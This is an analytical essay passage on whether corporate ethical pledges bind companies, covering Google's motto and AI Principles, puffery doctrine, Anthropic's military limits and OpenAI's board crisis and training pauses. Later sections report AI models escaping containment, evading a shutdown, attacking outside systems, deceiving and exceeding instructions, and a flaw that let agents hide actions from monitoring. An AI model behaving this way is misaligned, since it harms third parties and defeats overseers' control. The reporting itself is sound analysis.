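Employees had more success against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which Google supplied AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of them signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). The signatories cited "Don't be evil" as part of what set Google apart and warned that the contract would hurt the company's ability to compete for talent.

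Google then decided not to renew the contract. The petitioners' second argument may have influenced it more than the first, since it was competing for AI researchers who could easily find work elsewhere. But the two arguments are hard to separate, because some of those researchers had joined a company that told them not to be evil and to speak up, and they believed it meant what it said. Google therefore risked losing them if it ignored the motto, whether or not a court would have enforced it. Maven was also a small contract by Google's standards, so the company gave up fairly little revenue by letting it end.

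During the same weeks, between 21 April and 4 May 2018, Google removed the motto from the preface of its code of conduct but kept it in the last line. Many news reports said Google had deleted it. Search Engine Journal corrected them, reporting that the word "evil" had appeared four times in the code and now appeared once. Connecticut Public repeated the mistake in 2021, when it found the phrase in a newer version of the code and wrote that it was unclear when Google had "re-introduced" it.

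Google's code of conduct, which still covers its staff, retains the motto. Google ends the version dated January 2024 by asking staff to remember "don't be evil" and to speak up if they see something they think isn't right. Its parent company, Alphabet, never adopted the phrase. When Google reorganised under Alphabet in 2015, Fortune (2015) reported that the new parent's code left the motto out, and that critics had called it ambiguous and potentially hypocritical. In its *Code of Conduct*, Alphabet tells employees to "do the right thing", which it defines as following the law, acting honourably and treating colleagues well.

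Google moved the motto to the end of its code of conduct during the Maven protests. The move looks like a demotion and the timing invites suspicion, but no published evidence connects it to the protests. The motto didn't forbid anything specific, so moving it didn't make it less binding.

### The employees who said it was in their contracts

Rebecca Rivers, Sophie Waldman and Paul Duke, three former Google software engineers, tried to make the motto legally binding. In 2019 they had circulated a petition asking Google to promise publicly not to work with US Customs and Border Protection. Google fired them that November, accusing them of "clear and repeated violations" of its data security policies and of looking at information outside the scope of their jobs. They replied that every Google employee could see that information, according to ABA Journal's *Google violated its 'don’t be evil'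 code*.

In November 2021, former Google employees sued the company in a California court for breach of contract. They had signed conduct rules that included "Don't be evil" when Google hired them. They argued that they had followed the rule by opposing work they considered evil, and that Google had punished them for it. Their lawyer, Laurie Burgess, told Connecticut Public that juries interpret all sorts of contract terms. She said that since Google could fire people for failing to abide by the motto, "it must have meaning."

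Burgess's argument has a gap, because a rule can have meaning without binding both sides. A restaurant that requires its waiters to wear black can dismiss one who wears yellow, but the waiters can't sue the owner for wearing yellow. Burgess needed to show that Google had promised its staff something in return. Google's invitation to speak up may have been a better basis for that, since it is a kind of promise about how the company will treat people who do. Google's current code also prohibits retaliation against workers who report possible violations, and a jury could apply that rule without deciding what counts as evil.

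No court decided the matter. In March 2022 Google settled the lawsuit together with a case before the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that protects workers' right to organise. O'Brien reported in *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing* that the terms were secret. Google said it was pleased to avoid years of legal proceedings. Waldman had mixed feelings and told Vice, "I wish we could have directly gotten Google to change their policies." The settlement can't show that the motto was enforceable, because the labour case gave Google another reason to settle.

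When they sued, the three said Google had realised that the motto was "both costing it money and driving workers to organize", but wanted to keep the benefit to its image. This is a harsh judgement of Google, but it differs from the sceptical view of founding pledges, because a motto that costs a company money has constrained it, at least for a while.

### Why courts treat most ethical slogans as puffery

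American courts call statements like "Don't be evil" puffery, meaning praise or promotion so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it. Companies are generally not liable for it. A café can call its coffee the best in the world because nobody can prove otherwise and nobody takes it literally, but if it falsely says the coffee contains no caffeine, a customer kept awake by it may have a case.

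Shareholders ran into this problem when they sued the computer maker Hewlett-Packard. In 2006 the company admitted hiring detectives who spied on its directors, employees and journalists. It then strengthened its ethics code, and its chief executive, Mark Hurd, publicly promoted its high standards. Hurd resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had broken the code. The shareholders argued that the praise for the code had misled them.

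In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Hewlett-Packard's shareholders had failed to state a claim, as Justia's *Retail Wholesale Union v. Hewlett-Packard Co* (2017) summarises. The court considered a code of ethics aspirational. It sets out how people in a company ought to behave, so one person's misconduct doesn't make it false. The judges also worried that a ruling for the shareholders could turn all corporate wrongdoing into securities fraud, since almost every company has a code that forbids wrongdoing.

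Pomerantz's *Misrepresentations About Company Ethics Policies Should Be Actionable* takes the opposing view that investors should be able to sue when a company makes false statements to them about following its own ethical standards, because serious ethical lapses have caused so many corporate scandals. Pomerantz is a law firm that represents investors, so it would gain from more such lawsuits. It concedes that courts have been reluctant to let these cases proceed.

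Specific statements carry much more legal risk. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company also argued that its advertisement was a "mere puff", but it lost because it had named a sum and said the money was in the bank. Under this doctrine, a company that wants the goodwill from an ethical statement without the legal risk has a reason to speak vaguely about humanity and leave out anything a court could check.

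The puffery doctrine also rests on the doubtful assumption that reasonable people ignore vague statements. A court would probably treat the start-up's statement in Burbano's experiment as puffery, but freelancers who read it seem to have lowered their prices.

The puffery doctrine doesn't depend on whether the speaker was sincere. Buchheit may have meant his motto, and a court could still treat it as puffery. So if a lab escapes liability because a court treats its pledge as puffery, the ruling isn't evidence that the pledge was insincere.

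### The AI Principles: specific, but easy to remove

After Maven, Google made a much more definite promise. On 7 June 2018, days after confirming that it wouldn't renew the contract, it published its AI Principles. AP reported that Google pledged not to use AI for weapons, for surveillance that violates international norms, or in ways that go against human rights. Google titled this list "AI applications we will not pursue". It also said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

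Kelleher's headline called this pledge vague, and parts of it were. Whether surveillance violates international norms is debatable, and a separate ban on technologies likely to cause "overall harm" left Google to weigh the harm itself. But the ban on weapons prohibited a specific act, which the motto had never done. It passes the first of the three tests for a binding text, a specific condition. It fails the other two because outsiders couldn't enforce it and Google could rewrite it at any time.

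The principles had some influence. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would comply with them. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, and Amazon was the favourite, so Google might not have won anyway. Four years later it won a share of the replacement contract while the ban on weapons was still in place.

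Google removed the ban on 4 February 2025. In *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, Love, Solon and Alba (2025) compared the new page with old screenshots and found that Google had deleted the whole passage on applications it would not pursue. When they asked Google about the change, a spokesperson sent them *Responsible AI*, a Google blog post by Demis Hassabis and James Manyika. Eleven years earlier, Hassabis and his co-founders had made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google.

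Hassabis and Manyika gave three main reasons. AI had grown from a niche research topic into something billions of people used, governments and international bodies had published their own standards, and democracies ought to win what was now a global competition for leadership in AI. They thought companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security". They did not mention weapons or surveillance.

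In 2018, Google ruled out weapons whatever the benefits, and weighed benefits against risks for other technologies that could cause harm. It now applies a similar test to all its work, asking whether the benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks", so it could decide that a weapon is worth building. It still promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

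EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement by a privacy group, called the rollback a broken promise. Google can answer that it said in 2018 that it would adapt its approach as it learned. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of lying, but a weaker one against Scanlon's principle of fidelity. Google's staff had demanded an assurance, Google knew they wanted it, and it published the principles at least partly to reassure them. An engineer who stayed in 2018 because of the ban on weapons has a better complaint than someone who only read OpenAI's launch announcement.

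Staff pressure, competition and politics had all shifted in favour of removing the promise by the time Google withdrew it, so the removal can't show which of them mattered most. Sceptics can point out that Google made the promise when thousands of employees were protesting and researchers were hard to replace, and withdrew it when it had much less to fear from its staff. By then it had cut about 12,000 jobs, in 2023, and had fired dozens of people in 2024 after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also opened their models to American defence work during 2024, so a sincere executive could have concluded that Google's refusal no longer kept AI out of the military. Fortune (2025) also noted that AI companies in the United States had just been freed from some obligations, such as sharing the results of safety tests.

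### How far the comparison goes

The AI Principles are a closer precedent for the labs' pledges than the motto. Google's ban on weapons and Anthropic's commitment to pause were both specific and voluntary, and each company cited competition when it withdrew its promise. The ban on weapons lasted less than seven years, while the motto has lasted more than 25. Google never had to repeal "Don't be evil" because it could nearly always claim to be complying. The survival of a vague pledge, such as a promise to benefit humanity, is therefore poor evidence that a company has kept it.

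Google's experience also suggests that a vague pledge depends on employees for its force. Each time the motto seems to have changed a decision, someone inside the company was willing to invoke it, and the leaders either agreed or needed that person's goodwill. The engineers who opposed Maven had that leverage, but the three who opposed working with the border agency a year later lost their jobs. An AI lab whose employees hold valuable shares and can find work anywhere may be easier to hold to its word than Google was in 2019, although the shares also give those employees a reason to keep quiet.

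The comparison fails in one important respect because Google never claimed to be a charity. It was an ordinary company when Buchheit proposed the motto, and Page told investors that doing good would make their shares more valuable. Nobody donated money to Google because of the motto, and no attorney general had charitable assets to protect. OpenAI took donations as a nonprofit and had legal duties as a charity. A court could dismiss a claim that Google had been evil without casting doubt on OpenAI's duties.

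Several of the labs' pledges were also more specific than Google's motto, because they named actions the labs would take. OpenAI promised the public that it would share any patents, and Anthropic promised the British government that it would pause. Anyone who says these pledges were only slogans, like Google's, has to explain why the labs made them so much more detailed than a slogan needs to be.

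## What labs did when keeping a pledge was expensive

If labs never meant their founding pledges to bind, we would expect them to break those pledges once keeping them became expensive. Keeping a pledge at little cost proves little. In the earlier example of the eighty labs, breaking a pledge cost $4 million in resignations and bad publicity, so even a cynical founder would have spent $3 million to keep one, but not $10 million. The cases that matter are those in which a lab gave up more by keeping its pledge than it stood to lose by breaking it, and outsiders can only estimate both amounts.

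### The chatbot Anthropic held back

Anthropic had a working version of Claude months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but chose not to release it. TIME later reported that Amodei was afraid of setting off a race. By the time Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million users.

The delay turned out to be a huge sacrifice, because Claude might have been the first chatbot to become famous. But Anthropic's founders probably thought they were giving up much less, since nobody there could have known this in 2022. Even OpenAI expected little of ChatGPT, which it released as a "research preview". Anthropic had also raised $580 million that April, so it could manage without customers for a while.

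No public pledge required Anthropic to delay releasing Claude, so the delay is better evidence of what the founders cared about than of whether they kept their word. They got no credit for it at the time, because the public didn't know. Anthropic described the decision in March 2023, when it had a product to promote, but a founder who only wanted to look careful would have announced it sooner.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

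In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon. The contract ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human decision. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until the end of the week to agree.

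Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

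The contract was small beside Anthropic's revenue, but the label threatened its business with every company that worked for the military. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026. Companies that sue have a reason to overstate their losses, and Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion when it went public that November. Still, Amodei had to decide in February, when he knew what the government was threatening but not how courts or customers would react.

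Refusing also had advantages. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend, and Anthropic might have lost some researchers if it had given way. A cynical chief executive who thought his staff would otherwise leave might have refused too, but he would have been taking an unusually large gamble on how they would react.

On the day Hegseth set his deadline, Anthropic published a version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its commitment to pause. It defended the change by arguing that one lab's restraint achieves little when its rivals carry on. The same argument applied to the Pentagon's demand, since OpenAI reached its own agreement with the military within hours of the deadline, but Anthropic did not use it as a reason to comply.

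The two decisions can be reconciled. A long pause might have ended Anthropic's chance of competing, while losing a customer, even a very powerful one, did not stop it from training its next model. People also often refuse to take part in something they think is wrong even when it will happen without them. But the contrast suggests that Anthropic's leaders will accept heavy losses to keep a limit they still believe in, and much smaller losses to keep one they have come to think was a mistake.

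The limits were not a founding pledge. Anthropic set them in its rules for customers and in a contract, some years after it started.

### OpenAI's failures in 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to be able to put the mission ahead of everyone's financial interests. In June 2023, Altman told an interviewer, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." Five months later, four of the six directors fired him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

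More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Many had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have made those shares almost worthless. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, reportedly told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever, the only one of the four who had co-founded OpenAI, changed sides within three days and signed the letter. Altman returned after five days.

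The directors never said that Altman had broken a safety pledge, and a law firm that reviewed his dismissal later attributed it to a breakdown in trust. So the episode shows whether the nonprofit could control the company, rather than whether it would enforce a safety pledge. It had control on paper, but enforcing its decision would have meant losing most of the staff and the investors' support, and the directors backed down.

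Altman had left himself open to dismissal, without the special votes that Anthropic's founders hold, though sceptics can fairly say that this kind of control was worth little. A founder who had planned from the start to ignore the board could have protected his position better, unless he was confident that the staff would get him reinstated.

OpenAI's other failure that year concerned a pledge of a specific amount of compute. In July 2023 it announced a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years, and advertised jobs there in the same announcement.

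That promise was less generous than it sounded, because the team's share would shrink as OpenAI's computing supply grew. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023 and doubled its supply every year. If the team could use 20,000 chips throughout the four years, its share would fall from 20% to 10% after one year, 5% after two and 2.5% after three. If OpenAI instead meant one year's use of 20,000 chips, spread evenly over the four years, the team would have 5,000 chips at a time, and its share would fall from 5% to about 0.6% after three years.

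Even so, the team didn't get what it was promised. Leike resigned in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever, and wrote that his group had at times struggled for computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never gave it close to 20%.

OpenAI's leaders broke this promise less than a year after making it. ChatGPT was already popular when they made it, so they knew that customers would compete with researchers for chips. They could not say that they had yet to learn how much computing power AI needs, or blame investors for demanding a new legal structure. Demand may have grown faster than they expected, and Sutskever, who co-led the team, left the board in November 2023. But neither fact explains why OpenAI announced a precise percentage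 if it was not prepared to reserve the chips.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI behaved more cautiously three years later. In its *Preparedness Framework*, the company promises to withhold any model with a "High" capability for serious harm until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development too. An internal group recommends the safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

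On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right protections, as the framework required. Later that month OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward, for models it was preparing to release. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* added that OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold. The company also tightened network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

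Karnofsky described enormous pressure at Anthropic to conclude that models had not crossed its thresholds. OpenAI's leaders probably felt similar pressure, and they chose the more expensive conclusion. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks before, so few people would have believed a claim that its models were harmless. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the slowdown to an unreleased model's escape from its test environment. OpenAI also delayed Astra only briefly, releasing it in early September.

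On 20 September another research model got past a filter that should have kept it offline and contacted an outside chatbot while working on a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

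OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also abandoned the model that had escaped, losing whatever it had already spent on it, and planned to train a new one from scratch. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

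OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. If its dates are right, it had stopped training five days before the announcement, so it probably didn't stop for good publicity. It may still have timed the announcement to soften the news about its agents.

KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes OpenAI's promise to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That wording left the decision to OpenAI. In a review earlier in the year, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but in October they said they had not verified the fixes.

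On 28 September OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable successor planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The company had intended to put the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

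Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected the model to be a major improvement, especially on work without human help. But OpenAI had launched three other models that month, so customers had plenty to use. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and a bank would not want it handling accounts, whatever the bank thought about the long-term risks of AI. Jain's reasons concerned the model's behaviour, not a dangerous capability, so the cancellation doesn't clearly show OpenAI keeping the pledge in its framework.

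### Why a lab without principles might have paused too

By September 2026 OpenAI had good legal reasons to be careful. The Senate and California's attorney general were investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, and any of them might have had a stronger claim against the company if it had carried on as before.

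Some of its promises had also acquired legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices matched that law and European rules, though it said some of them went further. A company that announced that a threshold might have been crossed and then ignored its own framework would have risked those fines.

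Pausing may also have cost OpenAI less than it seemed. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. If OpenAI could use some of the idle training computers to serve customers, it recovered part of the cost.

Altman told staff that month that he was considering a voluntary pause with rival labs. The company also began to campaign for international standards on "how development should slow or stop". This could reflect a sincere worry about AI, a wish to stop competitors from catching up during a pause, or both. TechSpot links Altman's and Amodei's calls to slow down to an antitrust lawsuit. Labs that promise to pause only if their rivals do may therefore find it legally difficult to agree on a pause.

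### Studies that score the companies

Individual cases may be unrepresentative, so it helps to check many commitments at once. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and nine more companies signed later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models. They searched for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024.

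The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, equivalent to 25 of 30 questions, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 of them scored zero.

The low security scores can't show how many companies broke the commitment. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, and companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret. Some of the companies also hardly develop models at all. Sceptics would still expect companies to neglect security, because it is expensive and hard for the public to see.

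High scores are hard to interpret too. One question asked whether a company advanced AI safety research. A lab would get a yes whether it gave a fifth of its computing power to such research or a hundredth. OpenAI's broken promise to Sutskever and Leike's team was about that share. Wang and colleagues also point out that companies may have done many of these things without having promised anything.

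The commitments required little that would have been painful. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary written soon after the first companies signed, Ee and O'Brien noted that the commitments did not say how test results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could test a model, find it dangerous and release it anyway without clearly breaking its word. Even a perfect score for keeping the commitments would be weak evidence of what a lab would do when a pledge threatened its revenue.

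The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades cover more than promises. Axios reports that seven outside reviewers judged nine companies on 37 indicators, relying mostly on public documents and a survey that five companies completed. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Anthropic's C+ reflects how safe the reviewers judged its practices to be, not how many of its promises it kept. The reviewers already had strong concerns about advanced AI, and Mistral complained that their approach penalised companies that let anyone download their models. Their finding that four labs had weakened pledges to pause is less open to dispute, since anyone can compare the old texts with the new ones. It is also the most relevant result for the cheap-talk view, because pausing would have been among the labs' most expensive promises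 to keep. The labs weakened these pledges before they had to act on them, so nobody found out whether they would have paused.

### What later conduct reveals about the founders

Leaders leave or change their minds, so a lab's conduct ten years on is imperfect evidence of what its founders intended. Suppose that 100 labs have sincere founders and 100 have insincere ones, and that 60 of the first group and 20 of the second keep an expensive pledge. If a lab keeps its pledge, the chance that its founders were sincere is then 75%. Now suppose that new leaders have taken over half the labs in each group, and keep 40% of pledges whatever the founders wanted. The numbers that keep their pledges become 50 and 30, and the chance falls to about 63%. A broken pledge also becomes weaker evidence that the founders were insincere, because the chance that they were sincere rises from about 33% to about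 42%.

The table compares the main acts of restraint on three points that affect how much they reveal.

| Act of restraint | Founders in charge | Cost they could foresee | Publicity or legal benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Claude, 2022 | Yes | Moderate | Almost none at the time |
| Anthropic keeps its military limits, 2026 | Yes | Large | Publicity, but a legal fight |
| OpenAI pauses training, August and September 2026 | Altman and Brockman | Small to moderate | Both |
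| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Altman and Brockman | Moderate | Both |

Anthropic's decision in 2022 is the best evidence about a lab's founding. The founders made it about a year after starting the company, when they had little to gain from looking careful. It makes it hard to believe that they invented their concern about a race to attract recruits, though it doesn't show that they would honour every later commitment.

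The refusal in 2026 also holds up fairly well against the objections. The same people still ran Anthropic, and the threatened penalties were larger than a company would normally accept for good publicity. The refusal is strong evidence that they were willing to make sacrifices. It is weaker evidence of what they meant in 2021, because five years had passed and they were defending a limit they had set later. As with Google's withdrawal from China, the leaders were also acting on a principle they still held, which is easier than keeping a promise they had come to regret.

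OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are weak evidence about whether it meant its 2015 pledges to bind. They lasted days or weeks, and they came when investigators were already asking questions and the law had changed. A company with no ideals might well have paused too after its agents had broken into other people's systems. The pauses do count against the crudest sceptical prediction, that a lab will never delay its work for safety.

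Altman's return reveals more about OpenAI's staff and investors than about its founders, since the directors did try to use the power they had been given. OpenAI's failure to keep its 20% promise is harder to excuse. By Ayres and Klass's test, the short gap between promise and breach counts against OpenAI's leaders, who were much the same people throughout. They may have meant to deliver but never worked out what the figure required, which would fit the weak version of the sceptical view. The promise came too late to show what anyone intended in 2015, but the quick breach weakens the defence that OpenAI's leaders gave up pledges such as the profit cap only when years of unforeseen costs had left them little choice.
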